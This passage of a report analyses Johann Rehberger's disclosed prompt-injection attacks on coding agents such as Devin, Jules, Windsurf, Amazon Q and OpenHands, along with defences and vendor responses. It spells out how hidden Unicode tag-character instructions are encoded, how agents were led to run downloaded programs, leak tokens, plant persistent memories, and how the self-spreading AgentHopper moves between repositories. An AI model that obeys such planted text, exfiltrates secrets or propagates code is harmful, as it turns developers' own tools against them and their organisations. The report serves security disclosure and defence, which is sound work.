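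Users could switch off individual tools, including the one that posts messages, but they could not require approval before a tool ran. Rehberger wanted three settings for each tool: off, automatic, or only with approval. Google's Antigravity also lacked the approval setting when he tested it in November 2025. Embrace The Red suggests a possible compromise in which tools that only read data run automatically and tools marked as destructive or as reaching outside systems need approval, but it warns that a read-only tool can still leak data.

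### OpenHands' defence of the design

OpenHands published an unusually frank account of prompt injection four days after Rehberger's second post on its product. In *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*, Brennan (2025) accepts that an agent is vulnerable if it can read untrusted material and also destroy things or send data out. He points out that a single command for fetching web pages lets it do both. But he thinks the danger is manageable, and his reasons are better than Rehberger's posts might suggest.

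#### Models often refuse

Brennan had OpenHands, running Claude Sonnet 4, open a page that told it to download a script and run it immediately. The model refused and warned the user. It also refused to send a GitHub token to a harmless-looking address. When he tried the script again with a less suspicious address, the model inspected it but didn't run it.

Brennan rightly concludes from his test that refusal is a "soft block" that some other wording might defeat. Rehberger had already found such a wording when he stole a GitHub token from OpenHands. Brennan adds that OpenHands can run on different models, and that some may be more likely than Claude to do damage. A user who switches to a cheaper model could weaken this protection without noticing.

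Newer models refuse malicious instructions far more reliably than any available to Brennan. Willison reports an Anthropic evaluation from 2026 in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where automated checks replace most approval prompts. If the attempts were independent, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for attacks like the ones tested, and it doesn't cover attacks nobody thought to include. Willison suggests one such attack, in which a software package has routine-looking instructions to fetch some files before running the tests, but the program that fetches them is malicious.

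An automated check can also block a defensive action. In August 2026 Willison described a test by Rehberger in which auto mode allowed a malicious program to start. In a few runs Claude detected the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

#### Approval prompts cost a lot and add little

Brennan considers approval prompts a stopgap. He writes that they are tedious and that engineers will "blindly hit 'yes'" or tell the agent not to ask again. Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of prompts fits this. Rehberger also dislikes the prompts and says that users are "basically trained to click approve", but he still considers the prompts the best mitigation the industry has for consequential actions.

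The two are partly talking about different approval prompts. Brennan has in mind an agent that asks before doing almost anything, and his objection is strong in that case. In the Devin takeover, a request to run a downloaded debugging tool would have been one of many similar requests, and a busy developer might well have approved it. But opening a port to the internet is rare, and a developer who had only asked for help with a bug would have had good reason to question it. A single prompt would have been a small interruption. The same is true of posting to a public Slack channel.

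#### Containers protect the user's computer

OpenHands runs each conversation in a container, so a hijacked agent that deletes every file it can find destroys its workspace but not the files on the developer's laptop. This is considerably safer than Copilot or Kiro, where the attacker's program ran with the developer's privileges.

As Brennan says, the container doesn't protect what the user puts inside it. The GitHub token that Rehberger stole from OpenHands was in the container. An attacker who has a copy can use it from anywhere while it is valid, even after the container is deleted. It may also give access to many more projects than the one the agent was working on. Isolation has therefore moved much of the risk from the developer's computer to the developer's accounts, which may be worth more to a company.

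Embrace the Red advises against connecting Devin's isolated machine to a company's private network, because whoever controls that machine could then try to reach other machines on the network.

#### Developers already run strangers' code

Programmers routinely install packages written by people they have never met. Brennan notes that these packages have the same access an attacker would want, and that things mostly go well because developers stick to projects they trust. He gives two examples where things went wrong. Attackers tampered with the official installation script of Codecov, a testing service, and users of the popular framework VueJS were hit through node-ipc, a package it depended on indirectly. As with packages, he recommends using trusted sources with agents, and giving the agent a specific link instead of letting it look around.

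He argues that an attacker would have to get a user to point OpenHands at something compromised, and that this is about as hard as getting someone to install a random package. He had not seen a real attack by August 2025. Rehberger's OpenHands demonstration doesn't refute his argument, since Rehberger sent the agent to the hostile page himself.

In the Devin demonstration, the user named only a GitHub issue, and Devin chose to follow a link to a stranger's page. Anyone can write an issue on a public project, so even a trustworthy project can contain text from an attacker. Agents were also gaining more freedom to choose what they read. A week before Brennan's post, Google had announced that Jules could search the web on its own initiative. Sticking to trusted addresses also gives limited protection against ClickFix, which Rehberger notes attackers typically place on legitimate sites they have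 broken into.

Developers can check a package's reputation, and registries remove malicious packages, but it is much harder to screen a sentence in a bug report that does nothing until an agent reads it.

### What Rehberger would do instead

Rehberger wants vendors to treat agents as "potential malicious insiders" and limit them the way a company limits what one employee can do alone. His recommendations to Cognition follow from this view.

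He asked for out-of-band validation of sensitive operations, meaning approval given outside the chat. This suits unattended work reasonably well if such requests are rare, because the agent can wait or work on other things.

He also recommended that agents have no outbound internet access by default, that users assume any secret on the machine can leak, and that companies monitor these machines as they would any other. Devin's machine lacked endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious programs. For prompt injection, he suggested a monitor that steps in when the agent visits an unfamiliar site or downloads a program.

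The measures cover different attacks:

| Demonstration | Approval outside the chat | No outbound internet by default | Fewer secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin runs a hostile program | Helps only if such commands need approval | Blocks the download and the control server | Leaves less to steal |
| Devin leaks secrets through a chat image | No effect, because there is no tool call | No effect, because the user's browser fetches the image | Leaves less to steal |
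| Devin opens a port | The user can refuse | Blocks the attacker's page, but GitHub could carry the same text | Protects passwords but not source code |
| Windsurf posts a private message | The user can refuse | No effect if Slack is an allowed service | Helps if the Slack token covers few channels |

Limiting the secrets an agent can access is the only measure that helps in every row of the table, and it requires almost nothing from the vendor. It does make the agent less useful, because an agent without a database password can't test code that needs the database. Monitoring is not in the table because it mostly helps after an attack. Secrets leak in milliseconds, so an alert comes too late to keep them private, though the company can use it to identify which keys to cancel.

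Blocking the agents' internet access would have prevented the most serious results. Brennan nearly agrees. He recommends "hard policies", including lists of permitted domains, for organizations that run OpenHands on their own servers. But he writes that small startups generally lack the people and tools for this, which companies with thousands of developers already have. The disagreement therefore seems to be over the default setting. If network access is open by default, the customers least able to write a policy will go without one.

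### What Devin, OpenHands and Jules offer in 2026

Devin has changed the most. Cognition's *Security profiles* describes sets of restrictions that an administrator can apply to one session or a whole company. A profile can limit the machine to a list of permitted network destinations for shell commands, browsing, package installation and scripts. If Devin needs another destination, it asks for approval, which applies for the current session. Profiles can also restrict MCP servers, make access to repositories read-only and remove the machine's GitHub token.

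If an administrator makes a profile mandatory, neither users nor approvals during a session can loosen it. The same rules apply to sessions that Devin starts from other sessions, so a hijacked agent can't escape them by delegating the work. A tight allowlist would have kept Devin from reaching either Rehberger's website or his control server.

But each restriction is optional, and a session with no profile runs without these limits. A list can contain wildcards, which could repeat the mistake in Codex's list of domains. No profile setting covers opening a port to visitors. Companies that run Devin's sessions on their own machines have to enforce the network list themselves, because Cognition doesn't install firewall rules there. Devin's separate command-line program can also filter domains, but Cognition's guide to it still labelled that feature unstable in July 2026.

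OpenHands has developed the approach Brennan preferred, which is to check actions automatically and involve a person only when something looks dangerous. Its 2025 analyzer relied on a language model, and Brennan admitted that it could double an agent's costs and that attackers might persuade it to allow dangerous actions. Newer OpenHands documentation describes adding a fixed pattern check that immediately recognizes known dangerous commands. If the two checks disagree, the more serious rating applies. Under the documented settings, low-risk and medium-risk actions run without approval, and actions of unknown risk need confirmation.

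Using an analyzer's risk rating to decide when to ask for confirmation should produce far fewer prompts than asking every time. It also brings back the problem of deciding in advance which commands are harmless, and an attacker would probably aim for a "medium" rating. The checks apply to actions the agent takes in its normal loop. If a developer building on OpenHands has a program call a tool directly, the call bypasses both the analyzer and the confirmation.

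Jules still relies on isolating each task. Google's *Environment setup* says each task runs in a secure, short-lived virtual machine. This limits how long an intruder can stay but doesn't by itself limit what the machine can send out. Google has also made it easier to put secrets in that machine. *Use Environment Variables In Jules* (2025) announced that developers can store variables for a repository and choose, for each new task, whether Jules receives them.

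Letting the developer decide for each task whether to share environment variables with Jules is better than always sharing them. But once the developer agrees, Jules can read the variables until the task ends, even after it opens a page that nobody expected it to visit. Anthropic is blunter about the same kind of variable in Claude Code's cloud sessions. It warns users that any command Claude runs can read the variable, and tells them not to put API keys or other credentials there.

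## Hidden instructions, persistent memory and a self-spreading demonstration

A developer who read every issue before assigning it to Jules could still have passed on an attacker's instructions, because text can contain characters that do not appear on screen. Rehberger used such characters against four of the products he tested. He also showed that an attack on Windsurf could outlast the file that started it, and he closed the campaign with AgentHopper, a test program that spread from one developer's agent to the next. These attacks mostly built on flaws from his other posts, making exploits of those flaws harder to notice, longer lasting or able to spread.

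### Text that only the model reads

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that match the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks but are invisible. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* lists some of them. Adding E0000 in hexadecimal (base 16) to the number of any basic character gives the number of its tag counterpart. For example, a lowercase g is 67 and its tag counterpart is E0067.

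Most programs don't display these characters, so even a whole paragraph of them takes up no space on the screen. But the harness sends the model the stored text, which includes them, and many models can read tag characters as if they were ordinary letters. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside discovered this with ChatGPT in January 2024.

Rehberger soon built a tool for writing and decoding such text. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* notes that hidden text can exploit the human in the loop, because a person who copies, forwards or approves a passage also passes on its hidden text. Models can both read and write tag characters, which is how Devin's Slack link could contain a secret the user did not see.

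Many precautions against prompt injection depend on a person reading text. For example, VS Code's guide tells developers to read an unfamiliar project's settings files, and a team may review every change to its code. If the attacker's instructions are hidden, a careful reviewer could read the file line by line and find nothing wrong.

### The findings in four products

For Jules, Rehberger wrote a GitHub issue that visibly asked for a comment in the program's main function. In hidden characters, he also asked Jules to add another function, then compile and test the result. Embrace the Red reports that Jules added the function and ran the code in one go. Assigning the issue with a label was no safer, because Jules copied the issue's text into the task, including the hidden characters, and its interface did not display them either. The extra function only printed a message, but an attacker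 could have asked for a backdoor, and would not have had to wait for anyone to merge it because Jules ran the code itself.

Embrace The Red describes how hidden text made Amp leak an API key. Amp searched the environment variables for the key, put it into a web address, and then requested that address with its web page tool or by displaying an image. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* combines hidden text with the flaw in Amazon Q's approval of the find command, so that a file with nothing suspicious on screen could start a program on the developer's machine. Embrace The Red also lists a post on the same weakness in Windsurf, *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers*.

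Hidden text worked less reliably than plain text, though Rehberger gives no success rates. Jules did not always treat it as an instruction, and the Claude models in Amazon Q sometimes refused to follow it. Rehberger cautioned that it was often unreliable against GitHub Copilot. In the Amp and Amazon Q tests, he placed a short visible phrase before the hidden text to make it more likely to work, and an attentive reader might have noticed that phrase.

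Hiding the instructions therefore makes an attack somewhat less reliable. It could still be worthwhile, because a hidden instruction that fails may remain unnoticed until a different agent or a newer model reads it.

### Who should remove the characters

Rehberger reported the behaviour to all the major model makers, in most cases more than 16 months before the campaign. As far as he knew in August 2025, only OpenAI had dealt with it for every application, by removing tag characters before they reach the model. According to Embrace The Red, Anthropic did not intend to change its models, leaving the work to companies such as Amazon that build products on Claude.

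Google received Rehberger's report on February 22, 2024, accepted the problem as a valid bug and told the product team. As far as he could tell, it had not changed its models by the time he published the Jules post. The risk had grown since early 2024 as the Gemini models became more capable, and Gemini 2.5 frequently followed hidden instructions. At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, Rehberger called Gemini 3 "exceptional" at reading them, according to heise online's *39C3*. He wrote in his slides for that talk that Google had still not addressed the problem in the models or in the API, the interface through which other programs use them. By then he had also used hidden text to run commands in Google's Antigravity editor.

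When the security company FireTail reported the same kind of attack, Google replied that it "can only result in social engineering", which means tricking a person. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes this reply and reports that Google did not think a change would make its users safer. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) describes this as leaving the responsibility with the end user.

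Google's answer is partly reasonable for an email summary, where a user may have to believe a misleading sentence before any harm occurs. It does not fit Jules, which carried out the hidden instructions without anyone having to be misled. It also relies on users to spot the attack, even though they cannot see the hidden text.

There are reasons to leave the decision to application makers. An application can distinguish text the user typed from text that came from outside, and it can show hidden characters to the developer instead of silently deleting them. Tag characters also have legitimate uses. The emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain them, and a security analyst may want a model to examine a suspicious file unaltered.

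These losses are small compared with the benefit of having the model maker filter out tag characters, which protects every application, including those whose developers have never heard of them. Jules is a good argument for such a filter, because Google made both the model and the application, had known about the problem for well over a year, and still released a product that did not remove the characters.

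Reports conflict on whether Claude resists instructions in hidden text. FireTail found that Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. But Rehberger still counted Claude among the susceptible models in a September 2025 talk, according to Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*. Both could be right, since Claude refused some hidden instructions and followed others, and the two sets of tests used different products.

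Claude Code later improved. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes a test from early 2026 with a skill, a file of instructions that teaches an agent a particular job. Rehberger took a secure-coding skill from OpenAI's collection and added an invisible instruction to run a command. Claude Code ran the command, with auto-approval for shell commands switched on. When he tried again on February 10, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden characters and refused. He could not tell whether Anthropic had made this change deliberately, and the chatbot at claude.ai had no such protection for skills. He still named Gemini and Grok as models that follow hidden text.

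### What a filter would stop

Sourcegraph appears to have fixed Amp by removing tag characters from the input, an approach Rehberger considers simple and effective. The filter is an ordinary program that matches character codes, so an attacker's instructions cannot stop it from removing them.

A program can also search for hidden text without deleting it. Rehberger wrote a scanner that raises a serious warning when a file contains more than ten tag characters in a row, because a hidden sentence needs a longer run of them than an emoji does. He scanned OpenAI's skills and the public collection for the AI agent OpenClaw, and found mostly emoji and a few test files for other scanners. Attackers did not seem to be using the technique in either collection in early 2026.

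Other invisible characters can also hide text. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows that two of them are enough to encode any message, just as computers encode data in zeros and ones. This is less convenient for an attacker than using tag characters, which are unusual in that many models read them as instructions without further help. A filter for tag characters alone would block the easiest method but leave more laborious ones.

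Instructions can also be hidden in ordinary letters, because web pages and Markdown files may contain comments that a browser does not display. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes how a malicious comment at the end of an otherwise legitimate skill influenced models, which receive the file's raw text. A character filter would not have caught it. After the researchers added a system prompt that forbade sensitive actions, the models stopped making malicious tool calls and pointed out the suspicious text. Such a prompt is useful, but it depends on the model following it. Showing reviewers the raw file would be a more dependable defense against hidden comments, as long as they read it.

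None of these measures affects an attack in plain view, which is how most of Rehberger's demonstrations worked.

### How Windsurf's memory kept an attack alive

An injected instruction normally stops working once the session has ended and the hostile file is gone, because each new session starts with a fresh context. For the same reason, developers had to explain the same project to an agent every day, so vendors let agents keep notes. Windsurf's agent could save a fact or preference as a memory without asking the developer, and the harness supplied that memory to the model in later sessions.

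Rehberger's attack used this feature as intended, except that the attacker supplied the content. Planted text led the agent to save a memory containing another instruction. From then on, the agent received that instruction alongside the developer's own preferences, from a source that the model and harness treated as trusted. Deleting the hostile file no longer ended the attack. The developer would have had to look through the saved memories and recognize the malicious one.

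In Windsurf, a saved memory could cause a data leak to recur. Adversa AI describes how the memory kept malicious image instructions active across sessions, and Windsurf's chat window loaded images from outside servers. A single image leak exposes only what the agent can read at the time, but with the memory in place, later leaks could expose a password the developer first used weeks afterward.

Rehberger calls this kind of attack SpAIware, a name he first gave to an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. According to Embrace The Red, planted text put spyware into ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the app then sent the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, including in future chats. OpenAI has fixed the app. In his slides, Rehberger outlines another version in which the memory made ChatGPT keep collecting new instructions from GitHub, so the attacker could change the task without reaching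 the victim again.

Similar attacks appeared in other products. In 2026 Embrace The Red combined a hijacked memory with a data leak to create a persistent backdoor in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Cisco altered Claude Code's memory so that the change survived reboots and affected every project and session. The altered memory made Claude Code give the developer insecure advice. Such advice does harm even if no data leaves the machine, so blocking remote images would not be a complete fix. In Claude Code version 2.1.50, Anthropic changed the system prompt to remove the capability that Cisco had exploited.

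The most direct defence is an approval prompt before the agent saves a memory. Agents save memories far less often than they run shell commands, so approval fatigue is less of a problem. The prompt has to show the full text of the memory, including any invisible characters. A developer who had only asked the agent to explain a file would have good reason to question a new standing instruction about images.

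The prompt would protect only the memory tool, though. Embrace The Red points out that an agent that can write files can create a new skill for itself or for another agent. The harness puts each skill's name and description into the system prompt from the start, so vendors need to protect skill folders in the same way as permission files.

### AgentHopper

For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, Rehberger knew of flaws in several popular coding agents that each let an attacker run code. He wondered whether one piece of text could exploit them all and copy itself, like the viruses that once spread between Commodore Amiga computers on floppy disks. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes the result, which spread as follows:

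1. A developer's agent reads planted instructions, and they lead it to download and run the AgentHopper program.
2. The program looks for other Git repositories on the developer's machine. It inserts the instructions at the beginning of source code there, commits the change and pushes it to GitHub.
3. A colleague who works on one of those repositories pulls the latest code, as developers do every day.
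4. The colleague asks a coding agent about the code. The agent reads the instructions, downloads the program, and the cycle starts again with the colleague's repositories.

The colleague may use a different agent, with different weaknesses. Rehberger solved this with conditional prompt injection, in which the planted text contains a separate set of instructions for each product. An agent can identify its set because its system prompt usually names the product. He had earlier used the same idea against Microsoft Copilot, with emails whose instructions depended on the reader's name or job title.

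AgentHopper relied on the editable settings of Copilot, Amp and Kiro and on Amazon Q's approval of the find command. The vendors had fixed all of these flaws before he published. He had Gemini write the program in Go, which works on several operating systems, and found the work "scary simple".

Rehberger controlled the test with a switch that required his approval before the program altered each repository, which confined it to the ones he had set aside for the demonstration. According to his slides, he also limited downloads of the program to certain internet addresses.

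The test showed that the same text could work on four agents and that an infected repository could pass the attack on. It did not measure how far the attack would spread among real developers. The attack would keep spreading only if each infected developer infected more than one other on average. Each new infection required a colleague to pull the altered code and open it with an unpatched version of one of the four agents. It also required the model to follow the instructions and permission to push to other repositories. Popular shared projects would make these conditions easier for an attacker to meet, while a developer who works alone would usually not pass the attack on.

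The fixes closed all four routes, and according to heise online, Rehberger says an attacker cannot get around them by rewording the text. But the design requires only a way to run code without approval, and researchers found new ones in Kiro and Amazon Q the following year. Users can also create one by running an agent with all confirmations off, and then the attacker needs no flaw in the product.

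### From virus to worm

Rehberger calls AgentHopper a virus because it spreads through user action. At each hop, someone has to pull the altered code and then have an agent analyse it. Until then, the planted text is only an odd comment in a source file. This reliance on users slows the spread and gives people time to notice the change.

Many companies use automated build systems, often called CI/CD, to fetch and test each new code change. Some of these systems now also run a coding agent, for instance to review the change or repair a failing test. Such an agent reads new code automatically. If it can also run commands and write to other repositories, it can spread the virus to them without any user action. Rehberger notes that this would turn the virus into a worm, but he did not demonstrate that version.

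A build system can also push a change within minutes, at night or over a weekend. Companies that use agents this way therefore have more reason to limit what the agents can write than companies whose developers start each task themselves.

### Stopping the spread

Rehberger's main advice to developers is to turn on branch protection and to put a passphrase on the keys they use to connect to GitHub and sign their work. Branch protection rules can block direct changes to a project's main version and require another person to review changes first. GitHub enforces these rules on its own servers, so a program that controls a developer's machine cannot switch them off unless the developer's account is allowed to.

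Narrowly scoped credentials also limit the damage. An infected agent whose token can write to only one repository can alter that repository but none of the others on the machine. An agent that only answers questions about code doesn't need write access to any repository.

| Defence | What it blocks | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Branch protection | Unreviewed changes to the main version | A reviewer misses hidden text, or opens the proposed change with an agent |
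| Credentials for one repository | Spread to the developer's other projects | Spread to colleagues on the same project |
| Passphrase on keys | Silent use of a stored key | Use of a key the developer has already unlocked, or of a separate access token |
| Sandbox around the agent | Access to other repositories on the machine | Changes inside the current project |

Branch protection and a filter for invisible characters work best together, because required review helps only if the reviewer can see the whole change. The reviewer should also avoid giving an unfamiliar change to an agent with write access, since the agent could become infected before anyone approves the change.

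These measures do not prevent the first infection, so Rehberger also hopes that GitHub and endpoint protection vendors, which can see across many more projects than any single developer, will watch for the same text appearing in many repositories. When he published AgentHopper, attackers had already begun to misuse coding agents and push stolen information to GitHub. Further supply-chain attacks followed in 2026.

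## Which vendors fixed, disputed or ignored the reports

Rehberger reported most of the campaign's flaws to vendors between March and July 2025. By August, some vendors had shipped fixes, while others had stopped answering his messages. His posts give the dates and the vendors' replies, and AWS later published its own dates for Amazon Q Developer and Kiro.

The table counts days from the private report to the fix, or to Rehberger's post if the vendor had not fixed the flaw by then. A dash means the vendor had already fixed it. Entries marked "Not found" may still have a date, an advisory or a fix.

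| Product (posts) | Reported | Fixed | Days | CVE or advisory | Status when the post appeared | Later fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trusted domains (1) | October 2024 | No | At least 274 | Not found | Open | Check on complete addresses, described in January 2026 |
| ChatGPT Codex (1) | June 10 | No | 53 | Not found | Rejected on the day of the report | Not found; azure.com is still in the preset |
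| Filesystem MCP server (1) | Not found | Version 2025.7.1 | Not found | GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w | Fixed | – |
| Cursor (1) | June 30 | July 7, released July 29 | 7, or 29 to release | CVE-2025-54132 | Fixed | – |
| Amp, settings (1) | Early July | Within days | A few | Not found | Fixed | – |
| Amp, images and hidden text (2) | June 14 | Soon after | Not found | Not found | Fixed | – |
| Devin (3) | April 6 | No | 122 to 124 | Not found | Open | Optional network limits by 2026 |
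| OpenHands (2) | March 13 | No | 149 and 150 | Not found | Open | Automatic risk checks; image fix not found |
| Claude Code (1) | May 26 | June 6 | 11 | CVE-2025-55284 | Fixed | – |
| GitHub Copilot (1) | June 29 | August 12 | 44 | CVE-2025-53773 | Fixed that day | – |
| Google Jules, hidden text (1) | May 26 | No | 81 | Not found | Open | Not found; models unchanged in December 2025 |
| Google Jules, other posts (2) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
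| Amazon Q, DNS leak (1) | Not found | July 29 | Not found | AWS-2025-019 | Fixed | – |
| Amazon Q, find command (1) | July 4 | July 17 | 13 | AWS-2025-019, no CVE | Fixed | – |
| Amazon Q, hidden text (1) | July 5 | August 8 | 34 | AWS-2025-019, no CVE | Fixed | – |
| Windsurf (4) | May; MCP report May 30 | No | 90 for the MCP report | Not found | Open | Not found |
| Deep research agents (1) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
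| Manus (1) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| AWS Kiro (1) | July 15 | August 1 (AWS) or by August 5 (Rehberger) | 17 or 21 | AWS-2025-019, no CVE | Fixed in Supervised mode | Approval for more files from version 0.11 |
| Cline (1) | May 29 | No | 90 | Not found | Open | Not found for the image leak |
| AgentHopper (1) | No new flaw | – | – | – | Used flaws already fixed | – |

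Vendors had fixed the flaws in 11 of the 29 posts by the time Rehberger published them. The flaws in 12 others were still open, and OpenAI had rejected the report behind another post. The AgentHopper post reused old flaws, and the outcome of the reports behind the other four is unclear.

Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft, Cursor and Sourcegraph had fixed every flaw the Month of AI Bugs published about their products, although AWS's fix for Kiro covered only one of its two modes. Cognition, Google, Windsurf, Cline and All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands, had open reports. OpenAI had one open report and one it rejected.

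These counts don't measure what share of reports AI companies fix in general. Rehberger usually waited about 90 days before publishing an open flaw, so a flaw he reported in July would normally appear in August only if the vendor had dealt with it. Vendors had fixed every flaw in the table that he reported in June or July, except the Codex one. Any others from those months that were still open may have been left out of the campaign.

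Where both dates are known, the slowest fix reached users after 44 days. Every flaw that was still open had been with its vendor for at least 81 days. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that getting a fix depended heavily on whether somebody at the company took up the report in the first few weeks.

### How the quick fixes went

Anthropic rated the Claude Code leak as high severity soon after receiving the report. Eleven days after the report, it said the leak was fixed. Embrace the Red notes that Claude Code updates itself, so most users would have got the fix without doing anything.

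Cursor's developers resolved the diagram leak in a week, but according to Embrace The Red they shipped the fix with the next major release, 22 days later. Users remained exposed until then, so a vendor's own "resolved" date can make its response look faster than it was.

Sourcegraph may have been the fastest vendor. According to Embrace The Red, it fixed Amp's settings flaw within a few days and also dealt quickly with the image leak. Rehberger gives no exact fix dates for Amp, so Sourcegraph is hard to rank against Anthropic or AWS.

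Microsoft took the longest of the companies with known fix dates, but it kept in touch with Rehberger. It confirmed that the Copilot attack worked and asked him follow-up questions. A few weeks later, according to Embrace The Red, it told him that it was already tracking the issue and would patch it by August. His post appeared on the day of the patch, as coordinated disclosure intends, so readers who learned of the flaw could also install the fix.

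### AWS's quiet fix and its refusal of a CVE

AWS repaired Amazon Q almost as quickly as Anthropic repaired Claude Code, but it disagreed with Rehberger about what to tell customers.

AWS had no public bug bounty programme, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so the researcher first had to find someone to report to. According to Embrace The Red, he used an email address from the Amazon Q extension's GitHub page, and AWS eventually asked him to report through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. Amazon's HackerOne programme didn't cover its AI products, and adding them took a few more days.

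He reported the find command on July 4 and the hidden text on July 5, so both dates given for the report in accounts of the case are correct.

AWS fixed the find command on July 17. Rehberger says it did so "quietly" in version 1.85 of the extension, while AWS says the fix was in version 1.22.0 of the language server, the component behind its editor plugins. The dates match, so both are probably describing the same fix.

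AWS then asked him to delay his post so that it could assign a CVE and coordinate the disclosure. About four weeks later, on August 18, the day before the post appeared, AWS decided that the attack "first requires system compromise" and would not get a CVE. He wrote on Embrace The Red that he did not understand what AWS meant and found it "a bit alarming" that customers would not hear about flaws with such serious effects. AWS also told him that it would issue neither a CVE nor a public advisory for the hidden text issue.

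Rehberger had delayed publication while waiting for a CVE that was never issued. The lack of one also affected customers, because many companies look for outdated software by comparing what they have installed with lists of CVEs, which would not include this flaw. Amazon Q had more than a million downloads. A company that had switched off automatic updates would have had no obvious reason to install version 1.85.

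AWS did issue CVEs for this extension in other cases. In July 2025 an attacker used a GitHub token with overly broad permissions to put malicious code into the extension's repository, and AWS shipped it in a release. The code told the agent to delete data from customers' computers, though AWS said that no customer lost any. AWS (2025) assigned the incident CVE-2025-8217.

Even then AWS was slow to tell the public. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* criticized it for publishing an advisory only after 404 Media had reported the story. A former AWS manager told the outlet that the silence was arguably a worse mistake than the malicious code. But the July incident differs from Rehberger's `find` attack in a way that helps AWS's case, because the malicious code came from AWS itself and customers received it without opening a stranger's file.

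#### What the October bulletin said

AWS published bulletin AWS-2025-019 on October 7, 82 days after it fixed the find command and seven weeks after Rehberger's post about it. The bulletin names the Month of AI Bugs, covers all four of the campaign's posts on AWS products, and lists the versions customers should install. In it, AWS thanks Embrace the Red, HiddenLayer and a researcher called MaccariTA. AWS thereby reversed its August position that it would publish no advisory on the hidden text, but it still assigned no CVEs to the four findings.

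The bulletin largely emphasizes the conditions an attack requires. AWS says that exploiting the find command requires "an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file", and that the DNS leak requires a developer to "accept a prompt-injected suggestion". AWS also advises customers to choose their own security controls under its shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and its customers.

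The description of the DNS leak says that the developer accepted a suggestion but also that the commands ran without confirmation, so it isn't clear what the developer accepted. The bulletin also lists Kiro 0.1.42 as affected, although it says elsewhere that this version contains the fix.

AWS told Rehberger that it had resolved the hidden-text flaw by August 8, but the bulletin groups that flaw with the find command under the July 17 release. The bulletin describes a new prompt before certain commands and does not mention removing invisible characters. A customer reading only the bulletin could not tell whether Amazon Q now filters them.

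### Whether opening a hostile file is the user's mistake

AWS never publicly explained what "system compromise" meant in this case. A plausible reading is that an attacker must first get a file onto the developer's machine, and that Amazon Q isn't responsible for how the file got there.

This position has some merit. Software can't stop people from downloading malicious projects, and a developer who builds and runs one may be compromised even without AI. Prompt injection also affects every current language model to some degree. If each successful injection counted as a product flaw, vendors would be publishing advisories for a weakness nobody knows how to remove.

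Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes a flaw that let a file's name alone give instructions to Windsurf's agent. Windsurf thought that workspace trust partly mitigated the flaw. OpenAI closed the Codex report as "Not Applicable" on the day it arrived. Rehberger records no fuller reason, but the attack worked only if users had turned on internet access, and Embrace The Red acknowledges that OpenAI's documentation clearly warned about the risk.

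The main objection is that a developer who asks an agent to explain a file has not agreed to run anything in it. Careful developers are supposed to read unfamiliar code before running it. Embrace The Red points out that in the Kiro attack, the user only had to chat about the project and never had to compile or execute its code. The system is also compromised only when the attack succeeds, not when the developer downloads a project containing the file.

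Microsoft's handling of Copilot also counts against AWS, because Microsoft assigned a CVE for a similar vulnerability. Rehberger notes that the attacks on Copilot and the AWS tool had the same result, and both began when a developer asked about a file containing planted text.

AWS itself did the same the following year. CVE-2026-12957, a flaw that Wiz found in Amazon Q, works only if the user opens a malicious project and, according to AWS, agrees to trust it. That involves the user at least as much as asking for an explanation of a file does. The Hacker News notes that the user's part is classed as "passive" in the severity score. The timing also differed. Wiz reported the flaw on April 20, 2026, and AWS fixed it on May 12 and published its bulletin on June 23, three days before Wiz published its own account.

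AWS also assigned CVE-2026-10591 to Kiro's task file flaw, which an attacker could exploit through prompt injection. AWS could reply that Wiz's attack involved no model, because the plugin itself started the commands, but that reply would not cover the Kiro flaw. AWS's practice in 2026 is hard to reconcile with its reasoning in August 2025, although it has not described this as a change of policy.

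Whether the product behaved as promised is a better test of a vulnerability than whether the user opened the file. Amazon Q normally asked before running commands that could change the machine, but the find command got around that rule, which makes this a vulnerability no matter who wrote the planted text. Codex is a harder case. It connected only to domains on a list the user had chosen, as OpenAI had documented, but few users would have guessed that the list allowed connections to a server that any stranger could rent. Devin came with no promise that it would ask first, so Rehberger's complaint about it concerns the design.

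The CVEs in the table roughly match the split between local and cloud agents. Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor received them, and all three run on the developer's own machine, where the installed version matters. A CVE is less useful to customers of a cloud agent because the vendor can update everyone at once. That reason doesn't apply to AWS's Amazon Q and Kiro, which people install themselves.

### Why some reports stalled

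The OpenHands and Cline reports stalled at submission. Rehberger sent each one privately to the maintainers through the security tab on the project's GitHub page.

He reported the OpenHands flaws on March 13 and followed up a week later, but got no reply. On March 30 he opened a public ticket pointing out that nobody was reviewing security reports, and someone replied confirming that they would look. He had planned to present the flaw and its fix in a conference keynote the next day, but took it out because there was no fix. According to Embrace The Red, he wrote again on June 18, without getting an answer, and on July 10, when he told All Hands AI that he would publish in August.

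Cline handled its report in much the same way. When it had not replied after 35 days, someone opened a public ticket complaining that nobody was looking at vulnerability reports. The project acted on the ticket and closed it the same day, but according to Embrace The Red, nobody then discussed the flaw or a fix with the researcher. He advised Cline to assign people to security engineering because it had left other reports unanswered too.

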